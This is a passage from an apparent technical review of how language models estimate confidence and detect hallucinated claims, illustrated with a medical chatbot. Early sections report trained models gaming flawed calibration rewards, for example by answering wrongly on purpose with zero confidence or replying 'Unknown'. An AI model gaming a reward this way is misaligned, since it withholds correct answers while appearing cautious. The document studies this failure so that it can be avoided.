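The last term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.33 for stating 0.9. Using the absolute difference between confidence and outcome as the penalty would reward exaggeration, because the average penalty for the same answer would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1.0.

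A model can avoid the Brier penalty entirely by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because the term p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, where they trained Qwen2.5-3B under different rewards. On easy mathematics problems, the model got 95% right when rewarded for correctness alone and almost none right when rewarded for calibration alone.

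Adding one point for a correct answer closes the loophole. A model that reports its true probability of being correct, p, then gets an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. If the calibration penalty counts double, the average is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward on hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose. In a reading test with some of the source passages removed, training for correctness alone gave 21% accuracy on the hardest questions and 63% on the easiest. Adding the doubled penalty cut these to 10% and 53%, while the single penalty left both almost unchanged.

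Some models trained under the flawed rewards answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. In a medical chatbot, that would be easy to mistake for caution.

Tan, Lin and colleagues found that rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models. They also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence less or more than underconfidence, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. A clinic might prefer a model trained with the heavier penalty on overconfidence. However, the experiments used models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters and marked every answer as entirely right or wrong, which doesn't suit a reply in which one of four claims is wrong.

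### Confidence inside a long answer

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to paragraphs by scoring the reader's forecasts. They count a model as calibrated if people who read its text can give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions. They first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate summaries of its own sampled answers, in which phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" reflected how often each claim appeared. The model then wrote paragraphs about trivia topics. A second model read each paragraph and forecast the answer to a question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Like the Brier penalty, this reward is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident errors more severely.

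The trained model had a much lower ECE than versions trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. The improvement carried over to biomedical questions and biographies, neither of which appeared in training. In a biography of Rory Byrne, the engineer whom Llama-3.3-70B wrongly called an architect, the trained model gave 75% confidence to the claim that he had been a chief designer for Formula 1 teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% to the claim that he had worked for Williams, Benetton and Lotus. Some of the gain in accuracy on biographies came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Similarly, a reply could score higher on accuracy by saying only that some painkillers can interact with warfarin.

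Later systems attach a number to each sentence or claim, which is easier for a program to use. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a logarithmic reward to train models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on biographies, where all methods scored the same kind of text and a fact-checking model judged its accuracy. LUQ is the entailment-based sampling method described earlier.

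| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| P(true) | 0.197 | 0.17 |
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.64 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.085 | 0.65 |

Training improved the model's stated confidence from almost useless for ranking sentences to about as good as LUQ, the sampling method. The trained model was much better calibrated than LUQ, which is unsurprising because LUQ had no marked answers for converting its scores into probabilities. It was also about 20 times faster. Combining the two methods improved the rank correlation by about 0.05 on average, so each seems to detect some errors that the other misses.

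Scoring individual claims has proved harder. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) first used a single reward for accuracy and calibration, and about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Training had made most claims correct, so high confidence was usually right. The rewards also compared whole answers containing different claims, so differences in accuracy masked differences in calibration. They instead trained confidence separately, on pairs of answers with identical claims but different confidence scores, then improved accuracy without changing those scores.

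On a set of everyday factual requests, this method had an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.541 for the untrained model's token probabilities. On biographies it had an AUROC of 0.676, slightly below the 0.691 for token probabilities. Both of the method's scores mean that a wrong claim gets lower confidence than a correct one only about two times in three.

### Probes that read along

A probe can score each token as the model writes it, so a service could stop a reply before the user sees an error. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. The main probes were trained on about 25,000 answers labelled this way, a small part of them short trivia answers. A detail's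 score is the highest score of any token in it, because a phrase such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits.

On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. On held-out health questions from HealthBench, the probe scored 0.87 and semantic entropy scored 0.60. A version of the probe that also adjusts the language model slightly during training reached about 0.91 on both sets.

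The stronger version is still not good enough for unsupervised use. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine details, it catches about 71% of invented ones. In a reply with 45 genuine details and 5 invented ones, it would raise four or five false alarms and catch three or four inventions. On short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a score was too high, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

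Another limitation is that the probes target invented details. In claim C, ibuprofen, warfarin and a dose of 1,200 mg all exist, and the error is in how the claim connects them. The probes still had some success on mathematics, where there are no such details to find.

A clinic without access to its commercial chatbot's internals could pass the chatbot's replies through an open model and read a probe there. When probes built on one open model were applied to text written by another, their AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on their own model's text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses a separate observer model, but makes no claims about medicine or law.

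### Where the labels come from

All the trained methods need ground truth during training rather than when the model answers. Band and colleagues took their answers from a trivia set, Zhang and colleagues had a language model check sentences against Wikipedia pages and search results, and Liu and Wang used an automatic web checker. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A human checker agreed with the system's labels in 84% of 50 cases. A probe trained on such labels also learns some of the labeller's mistakes, which a test using the same labeller may not reveal.

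Advice such as claim D has no label for a model to learn from. Liu and Wang went further and penalised any answer whose claims weren't objective and checkable enough. This penalty suits an encyclopaedia article, but a medical chatbot trained with it could learn to leave out advice such as "call your clinic".

### When the subject changes

The best argument for training a probe on labeled examples is that it can detect errors that resampling can't. Even if all ten sampled answers give the 1,200 mg dose, a probe trained on labeled examples of popular mistakes might still flag it. The TruthfulQA comparison supports this, since probes clearly outperformed semantic entropy on common misconceptions. The probe also needs almost no extra computation, because it uses numbers that the model has already computed.

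A probe may learn a feature that merely accompanies errors in its training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in a popular test with three tasks. Llama-2-7B made errors in 86% of its answers when turning data into text, but in only 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising. A rule that flagged all data-to-text answers and no others had an AUROC of 0.71. A leading detector based on internal signals scored 0.73 overall, but only between 0.40 and 0.64 within the separate tasks. When the researchers moved linear probes and other detectors to a different question set, nearly all performed close to chance. Similarly, if most errors in a medical probe's training data involved doses, the probe could learn to recognise questions about doses and flag good and bad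 doses alike.

Changing the subject causes similar losses. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on the activity of individual units inside models, and their AUROC fell from 0.783 on the subject they were trained on to 0.563 on other subjects. A detector can fail even when both sets of questions are medical. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical model BioMistral-7B scored 0.954 on the research questions it was trained on and 0.499, no better than guessing, on medical exam questions.

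Better training data can recover part of the loss. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was accurate. Each kind of answer appeared equally often with an accurate and an inaccurate word, so the probe couldn't succeed by relying on patterns such as longer answers tending to be wrong. Trained only on trivia, these probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74 on two other sets of short questions. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons.

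The HealthBench result looks better, with no drop from the main test. The probes were trained on long answers about many subjects, which probably helped, since probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long ones. However, the same system labelled both the training answers and the health answers, and it checked whether web sources supported the details, but not whether the advice suited a patient. A clinic would have to label a sample of its own replies to find out whether a probe works on them.

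## Benchmark experiments on short and long answers

A clinic choosing between these methods needs to see them compared on the same questions. Most papers compare a new method with a few others, so benchmark studies that test many methods together are more useful. Of the three largest that bear on long answers, one applies short-answer methods to claims, one focuses on claims, and one tests long scientific reasoning that ends in a short answer.

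### Thresholds from the wrong questions

Bakman and colleagues compared 19 methods, covering most of the kinds described so far. Seven use token probabilities (semantic entropy among them), seven compare sampled answers, three read the model's internal state, and two prompt the model to assess its own answer. The group tested all the methods on Llama-3-8B and all but the three internal-state methods, which need an open model, on GPT-4o-mini.

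AUROC measures how well a method ranks answers, but a clinic also has to decide where to draw the line. The researchers therefore set each threshold on 500 labelled questions and applied it to 1,000 others. They measured recall, the share of wrong answers that the method flags. Suppose a clinic picks a threshold that catches 80% of the wrong answers in its labelled cases, and the same threshold catches only 65% of them on new questions. The recall error is 0.15. The study averages this gap over every target from 0% to 100%:

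average recall error = average of |target recall − achieved recall|.

Zero is best. A threshold that flagged everything, or nothing, whatever the target would score 0.5.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, with thresholds from three sources.

| Method | Threshold from trivia | From Google questions | From school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
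| Kernel language entropy | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.173 |
| Classifier on internal state | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(true) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With P(true), a threshold set on other trivia questions missed its target by 3.5 percentage points on average, and one set on maths questions missed by 25.5. With a miss that large, a clinic aiming to catch 80% of errors might catch only 55%. Stated confidence did badly even when the threshold was set on the same kind of question, probably because a model that almost always answers "90" or "95" leaves few places to put a threshold.

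An uncertainty threshold chosen on one set of questions may not work on another, even if the method ranks answers equally well on both. For example, if every uncertainty score is 0.2 higher on the new questions, AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold flags many more answers.

Only four methods kept the error below 0.10 in every test, with both models and on both trivia and maths: semantic entropy; MARS, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer; and two versions of a measure of how far sampled answers lie from their common centre. LARS, a small network trained on token probabilities, had the worst result. With GPT-4o-mini, the threshold set on trivia had an error of 0.395 on maths, close to the 0.5 of a useless threshold, even though LARS had been trained on both kinds of question.

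Moving from trivia to arithmetic is a bigger change than most clinics would make. Small differences in these figures also mean little. For example, for GPT-4o-mini on trivia, semantic entropy had a lower error with the threshold from Google questions (0.029) than with the one from trivia (0.060). This error measure also ignores direction, so a threshold that misses wrong answers can score the same as one that flags too many answers.

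Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts. Typing errors and earlier chat messages made little difference to most methods. Telling the model to sound confident did more harm, especially to methods that use GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Methods that compare sampled answers were less affected. The instruction for Llama included the words "Avoid hesitation or uncertainty", which a clinic could easily write to make its chatbot more reassuring. For GPT-4o-mini, the group used an automated search to find the most damaging wording, so an ordinary instruction might do less harm.

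### Applying short-answer methods to claims

Most of the 19 methods expect a question and one short answer. The group tried three ways of using them on a single claim from a long answer, which claim C (1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day is safe with warfarin) can illustrate:

1. Keep the patient's original question and treat claim C as the answer to it.
2. Write a new question that claim C would answer, such as "How much ibuprofen a day is safe with warfarin?", and treat the claim as the answer to that.
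3. Put the new question to the model. If its answer agrees with claim C, score that answer. If not, give the claim the highest possible uncertainty.

Keeping the original question worked worst, while asking new questions about each claim and checking the answers against it generally worked best. This is partly because semantic entropy scores a question, not a particular answer to it, so all four claims in the warfarin reply get the same score if the question stays the same. A new question about the dose gets its own score, but a claim that contradicts every new answer could still look certain unless the answers are checked against it. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores helped almost every time.

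These tests used 50 requests for biographies and 50 questions about other subjects, such as the World Trade Organization and the fall of the Berlin Wall. Each model made between 1,049 and 1,780 claims in response to each set. Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, as in the false biography of Rory Byrne, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims would.

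The methods did best on short trivia, worse on biographies, and worst on the mixed subjects. The researchers measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks how much accuracy improves as the most doubtful answers are set aside. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On trivia, the best method scored 0.78 for Llama-3-8B and 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers show the long-answer scores only in charts and call the drop "non-negligible".

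Some of the drop may not be due to length. The trivia questions came with reference answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini graded the claims using Google results. Any grading mistakes would lower the score of even a perfect method.

### Claims in biographies and science answers

In a much larger experiment, Bouchard and colleagues gave five models 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about mountains, chemical elements, scientific laws and nerves in the human body. For each request, each model wrote one answer to be scored and ten more for comparison. The answers averaged 22 to 32 claims, depending on the model and subject.

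The table gives AUROC for support counting, the best graph measure, and the best version of re-asking. The last three columns are for science and geography.

| Model | Biographies: support | Graph | Re-asking | Science: support | Graph | Re-asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
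| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The best AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Support counting was always within 0.01 of the best, so the graph measures added almost nothing despite needing about three times as many comparisons. Re-asking scored much lower, and asking the model for its confidence did better than re-asking in seven of the ten cases.

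For every model, claims about science were harder to score than claims in biographies. Obscure subjects can't be the reason, since the researchers chose the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles. A difference in accuracy can't be the reason either, at least for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which got 72% of its claims right in biographies and 71% in science. A clinic therefore can't assume a score that works for one kind of factual answer will work equally well for another, even with the same model.

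Calibration was moderate at best. Support counting had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.17, and three of the graph measures had ECEs above 0.6. One of these was PageRank, whose scores sum to one across all the claims and answers in the graph, so each claim scores close to zero. This is why its ECE on Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies was 0.71, almost the same as the share of correct claims. Its AUROC was still 0.77, so the scores could be useful for ranking claims even though they could not be presented as probabilities.

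Scores for whole answers were even less reliable. The team averaged the support scores in each answer and compared that average with the share of claims that were correct. For Llama-4, the correlation was 0.70 on biographies but 0.09 on science. Using the average to pick the weakest science answers for expert review would have meant choosing almost at random.

Re-asking was much better at this task. On science answers, the correlation for its best version ranged from 0.37 to 0.61 and was the highest, or within 0.01 of the highest, for all five models. Omissions may explain the difference, since they lower support scores but not the scores from direct questions. Checking the sampled answers only for contradictions also ignores omissions, and it too beat support counting for all five models. The researchers suggest that the difference may also arise because errors in the claim scores accumulate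 when averaged.

### What the filter throws away

Deleting the lower-scoring half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's claims raised accuracy on biographies from 72% to about 90%. An average biography had 22 claims, roughly 16 right and 6 wrong. After filtering, it would have 11, with 10 right and 1 wrong, so the filter would remove six correct claims along with five errors.

If errors were independent, 31% of these 11-claim biographies would contain none. Errors probably cluster in biographies of little-known people, so the true error-free share is likely higher.

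Support counting gives lower scores to claims that the model makes only occasionally, so it is more likely to remove them even when they are correct. In a reply about warfarin, it could remove a correct warning about miconazole gel. The study measured the accuracy of the remaining claims and gave no extra weight to the ones a reader most needs.

The claim-level tests also excluded subjective claims, so the AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80 don't show whether a score can separate good recommendations from bad ones. For Llama-4's biographies, 7,972 objective claims remained. The average number of claims per answer implies a total of about 10,800, so the exclusion may have removed about a quarter. It removed very few from the science answers.

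### Long reasoning with a short answer at the end

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) use "long-form" differently in the third study, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. They had 12 models reason at length about science and maths problems, from school exams to graduate level, but every response ended in a number or a verdict on a multiple-choice option, which a program could mark.

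The group took 250 questions from each set and drew ten responses to every prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each of the four options right or wrong in a separate prompt, which reduces the chance that it picks an option because of its position in the list. Each multiple-choice question therefore took 40 responses. In total, the group collected 685,000 responses.

The researchers tested four scores: stated confidence, P(true), answer frequency and claim-conditioned probability. Answer frequency is the share of the ten responses that reach the same answer. To calculate claim-conditioned probability, the researchers took the other words the model might have written at each point, found the share of their probability that belonged to words that would keep the meaning, and multiplied these shares across the response.

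Only answer frequency was well calibrated. Stated confidence kept to a few high values, and in ordinary chat models it had no meaningful relationship with being right. It was somewhat better in reasoning models, most clearly OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the hardest questions. P(true) was close to 1 for several models whether or not the answer was correct, perhaps because a model that has just argued its way to an answer is committed to it. This is a much worse result than Cho and colleagues found on ready-made short answers. Claim-conditioned probability failed because of length: 500 tokens with a confidence of 0.99 each multiply to less than 1%. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion describes the criticised methods as well calibrated, which contradicts the results and is presumably a slip.)

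In a separate experiment, the researchers examined the probabilities that models assign to the letters of multiple-choice options. They included base models, trained only to predict text, and versions trained further to follow instructions. The further training tended to push nearly all the probability onto one letter, so the probabilities could convey little doubt. Reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen spread their probability more sensibly, but gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did not. The researchers suspect the difference comes from the developers' training methods, which are not public.

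Müller and colleagues also warn against relying on ECE alone. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is 0.01 on an easy exam where it gets 94% right, and 0.45 on a hard exam where it gets half right. The confidence is equally uninformative on both exams, and the ECE differs only because one exam is harder. In one real pair of results, scores with no meaningful relationship to correctness had a lower ECE than scores that clearly tracked it. A plot of accuracy at each confidence level would have shown the problem.

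Answer frequency performed well, but it is hard to use for advice. It is easy to check whether two responses to an exam question give the same number, whereas full replies to the warfarin patient would rarely match. The researchers describe the method as difficult or impossible to apply to open-ended questions, and they did not score individual statements within the reasoning.

### Agreements and conflicts

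Across the studies' different tasks, comparing several answers was usually more reliable than asking the model how sure it was. Support counting beat stated confidence in all ten of Bouchard's comparisons, and answer frequency beat it in Müller's. Thresholds tended to carry over better for methods that compare sampled answers than for the two that ask the model. In every study, results changed with the subject or difficulty of the questions.

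Bakman and colleagues found that re-asking was the best of three ways to adapt short-answer methods to scoring claims, while Bouchard and colleagues found it close to useless for scoring claims. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Bakman and colleagues did not compare re-asking with support counting.

The procedures also differ. Bouchard's version can give full confidence to a claim that all the new answers contradict, whereas Bakman's best version would give it maximum uncertainty. Bouchard's team used one question per claim, while Bakman's averaged over as many as five, which reduced the effect of any badly worded question. Very small claims are hard to turn into good questions, which may have worsened Bouchard's results further.

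Results from Fan and colleagues support this explanation. On biographies by six models, support counting alone had an average AUROC of 0.833. Measuring how uncertain the re-asked answers were, without checking them against the claim, gave 0.705. Combining support counting with a check for contradictions between the new answers and the original claims gave 0.864. The gain was smaller on broader topics, from 0.723 to 0.740. Re-asking therefore seems to be a poor replacement for support counting, but worth considering as an addition if the clinic can run the extra calls.

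The disagreement over thresholds comes largely from the choice of measure. Bouchard's team used F1 to conclude that thresholds transfer well, but accepting every claim in Llama-4's biographies would already give an F1 of about 0.81. The re-asking method scored 0.814 with a threshold tuned on biographies and 0.815 with one tuned on science. The most likely explanation for such similar scores is that both thresholds accepted almost every claim. Such thresholds would catch hardly any wrong claims, which Bakman's recall error would reveal. The safer conclusion is that a clinic should set its threshold using its own kind of question.

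Agreement between answers was well calibrated in Müller's study but only moderately so in Bouchard's, plausibly because the answers took different forms. A correct exam answer loses support only when the model gives a different answer, but a correct claim in a biography also loses support when other answers don't mention it.

Labelled examples can correct much of this miscalibration. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained classifiers to combine several scores into one. They tested these on short answers, code, and claims in long answers about rivers and edible mushrooms. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, including all eight with long answers. Its ECE never exceeded 0.06, and some of the gains appeared with only 100 labelled examples. Combinations trained on one set of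 questions and used on a related set still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases.

Ranking improved much less than calibration. On claims about rivers, the AUROCs that Chauhan and colleagues discuss range only from about 0.66 to 0.71. Combining scores without training can also make results worse. When Bakman and colleagues put all their methods on a common scale and took the plain average, the rejection ratio for GPT-4o-mini on trivia rose from 0.77 for the best single method to 0.83, but for Llama-3-8B on maths it fell from 0.72 to 0.62. A clinic would need its own labelled replies to find out whether averaging improved its results.

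## How far the correctness labels behind these results can be trusted

The scores in the last section compare a method's confidence with a grader's marks, so they depend on how good those marks are. For long answers, the grader is usually a second language model. A program splits the answer into claims, looks each one up on Wikipedia or in search results, and asks the model whether the retrieved text supports the claim. Some groups use human graders instead, and a few researchers, such as Mohri and Hashimoto, mark the claims themselves.

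Automatic marking can fail at every step. The splitter may drop a condition that made a statement true, or the search may find a page about someone else with the same name. For claim C, the invented ibuprofen dose, the search might find a daily limit for healthy adults, and the grader would then mark the dose as supported. The grader may also mark a true claim as wrong because no page mentions it. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) argue in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that splitting and checking both introduce errors that can badly distort the results. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *MCQA-Eval* that automatic marks are sometimes only 85% accurate, even on popular sets of short questions.

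### Random grading errors

Suppose a grader marks a share p of the claims wrongly, at random. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With 10% errors, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and a perfect method scores only 0.90.

This formula suits data in which about half the claims are wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a more general one, which simplifies to

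measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1).

Here a is the share of claims marked right that are right, and b is the share marked wrong that are wrong. If only 10 claims in 100 are wrong, a grader with a 10% error rate correctly marks nine of them as wrong, but it also marks nine of the 90 right claims as wrong. Half of the claims it marks wrong are actually right, so b is only 0.5, while a is 0.99.

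| True AUROC | Measured, half the claims wrong | Measured, one claim in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The same grader distorts results more when it marks a stronger model, because the model makes fewer real errors and the grader's mistakes account for a larger share of the answers labelled wrong. A low AUROC on a strong model's answers may therefore partly reflect poor marking.

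Random errors also affect calibration. If claims with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, this grader will mark only 82% of them right, and the method will look overconfident. With enough data, though, random errors don't change which method comes first, since they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion.

### Errors that the grader and the method share

The ranking can change when the grader's mistakes are related to the confidence scores. In an invented example, 50 answers are right and 50 are wrong, and each group has 25 long and 25 short answers. A method that treats long answers as doubtful has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. If the grader marks ten of the long right answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes, the answers labeled wrong are 35 long and 25 short ones, and those labeled right are 15 long and 25 short ones. The method's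 measured AUROC rises to 0.60, whereas ten random errors would have left it at about 0.5.

Santilli and colleagues found this problem in real evaluations. Many papers mark short answers by counting the words they share with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts and calculates

2 × shared words ÷ (words in answer + words in reference).

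If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the word-overlap F1 score is 2/7, or 0.29. The threshold for a correct answer is at least 0.5 in several papers, so this correct answer would count as wrong. Some confidence methods, such as the probability of a whole answer, also penalise length.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods under seven ways of marking answers, using four question sets and four models. Answer length alone was competitive as a confidence method when word overlap or a similar measure decided what was correct, but it came last when a language model did the marking. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and language-model graders agreed with them more closely than the other ways of marking did. However, their instructions were to compare the answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. The result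 therefore supports using a model to match an answer to a reference, which is easier than judging advice that has no reference.

Long answers may have a similar problem with obscure details. Support counting gives these details low scores, and the grader is also less likely to find a page that confirms them. If this happens, support counting would get credit for giving low scores to true claims. This is a conjecture, but it would affect the method that did best in the largest claim-level benchmark.

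Popular misconceptions are another source of shared error. If the chatbot and the grader learned the same wrong dose from the same web pages, the chatbot repeats it with confidence and the grader marks it correct. In the ten-claim example at the start, marking the invented dose correct raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.92. Santilli and colleagues warn especially against using the same model both to grade answers and to calculate confidence.

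The system that labelled details for Obeso and colleagues' probes caught 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. If those rates held for real answers and the system's mistakes were unrelated to the probes' scores, then by the general formula even a perfect detector could not score above about 0.83 against the system's labels. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.91, so either the system makes fewer mistakes on real answers or the probes have learned some of its mistakes along with the truth. Having people label a fresh sample would show which explanation is right.

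### Choosing a flattering measure

A researcher who can choose among several ways of marking answers can choose the one that makes a new method look best. To measure how much this helps, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each method ranked in the top three, first using the average over several language-model graders and then using the correctness measure that most favoured that method.

| Method | In top three, average of graders | In top three, most favourable measure |
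|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
| Average token probability | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

The researchers did this deliberately and don't accuse anyone else of it, but it can also happen by accident when each group uses its own marking rule. Widely used software caused one artefact by giving an answer zero if it or its reference was shorter than two words (for one measure) or four words (for another). Most of the reference answers in the question sets had only one or two words. The choice of cut-off can also change how methods rank. When Liu and colleagues moved the similarity score at which an answer counts as correct, one confidence method went from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

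Language-model graders avoid the worst of these problems, but different graders can give the same answer different marks, and sometimes the same grader does so when run twice. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend using several graders with different models and prompts, and averaging the AUROCs calculated from each grader's marks. With a single grader, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, or a margin of about 0.08 either way. Using four graders roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduced it little further. Many of the differences between methods in earlier sections are smaller than 0.04, though comparing two methods on the same marks cancels some of the noise.

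Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the graders make. The group tested graders on writing tasks with strict rules, where a program could check the result exactly. The graders' verdicts often differed from the program's, because a valid text could mean something completely different from the reference text. Only the largest models, given a specially adapted prompt, produced rankings of the confidence methods close to those based on the program's verdicts. Graders may make the same mistake with advice. "Try a heat pack" and "take paracetamol" can both be good answers, but a grader given only one as its reference may reject the other.

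### Long answers with an exact key

Amit and colleagues avoid graders altogether. Their benchmark, SALT, generates tasks whose long answer is known in advance, so a program can mark every item in it. The main results cover six tasks:

- multiplying matrices (grids of numbers)
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every number in one matrix by every number in another
- predicting the output of a piece of code
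- working out which statements follow from a set of logical rules
- writing the complementary letters of a DNA sequence
- collecting all the words of one kind, such as animals, from a passage in order

The group ran more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both now about a year old. It mostly calculated confidence from token probabilities, which did better than prompting the models to rate their confidence.

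Confidence scores were poor at identifying which item in an answer was wrong. For many models, AUROC within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. It was clearly better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, when the researchers pooled lines from different answers. But a method can get a good pooled AUROC by giving low confidence to everything in answers to hard questions, and a clinic that wants to filter claims can't use such scores to show a patient which of four claims in an answer to distrust.

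Reasoning made answers more accurate but made confidence less useful for ranking them. Models trained to reason were about 78% more accurate than otherwise identical models without that training. The median loss of AUROC was about 2% when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 5% for models trained to reason, and 12% for both together. The paper's main text gives the loss as 23%, so its size is uncertain. Calibration improved, but according to a statistical analysis, this was due to the higher accuracy.

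SALT also provides better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, as in the false biography of Rory Byrne. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Hard questions could also produce this pattern, so Amit and colleagues edited the models' unfinished DNA answers, corrupting correct letters or repairing wrong ones, and had the models continue. Each letter depends only on the input, so a mistake doesn't change what should come next. Corrupted beginnings still led to more mistakes, and corrupting letters lowered later accuracy more than repairing them raised it. Length alone also lowered accuracy, but nearly all of that drop came within the first 67 items.

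Even with an exact answer key, correctness labels depend on how answers are marked. SALT compares items by position, so if the correct sequence is A, T, C, G and the model skips the T, writing A, C, G, it gets credit only for the A. Aligning the sequences more leniently raised accuracy, especially on the logic task. Some high-confidence items marked wrong were therefore correct but in the wrong position, which may explain part of the poor ranking within answers.

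The bigger limitation is that these tasks are very different from advice. A matrix product has one right answer and no optional details, and it doesn't depend on a patient's history. The ranking of confidence methods on SALT agreed moderately with their ranking on competition mathematics (a correlation of 0.68 for AUROC at line level) but only weakly with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Results that transfer poorly to exam questions can't settle which method to use on a reply about warfarin. Amit and colleagues also left out methods that compare sampled answers, so support counting might do better at finding wrong items. SALT does show that grading errors don't fully explain weak claim-level results, since some of the weakness remains when the marks contain no errors.

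Liu and colleagues get exact correctness labels with less effort by using the answer key to multiple-choice questions. They present each option to the model as if the model had written it as a free answer, then score the model's confidence in it. The drawback is that the model might never have written those answers itself.

### Testing confidence without marks

Some faults in a confidence score can be detected without knowing the right answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) test whether confidence stays the same when only the wording changes, and whether it changes when the meaning does.

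One simulated method bases its confidence on how hard the question is, without using the answer. It gives "no" and "up to 1,200 mg" the same confidence, so it can't help a patient choose between them. Yet its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, which would beat most of the real results in the previous section.

The group then tested five methods on nine models, using 4,000 short factual questions. The table's first two columns show how much confidence typically changes (the average standard deviation) when the prompt is reworded and when the model phrases the same answer differently. Both should be small. The third column shows the extra difference in confidence between answers with different meanings, which should be larger.

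| Method | Reworded prompt | Same meaning | Different meaning | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| P(true) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Separate trained classifier | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Random numbers | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

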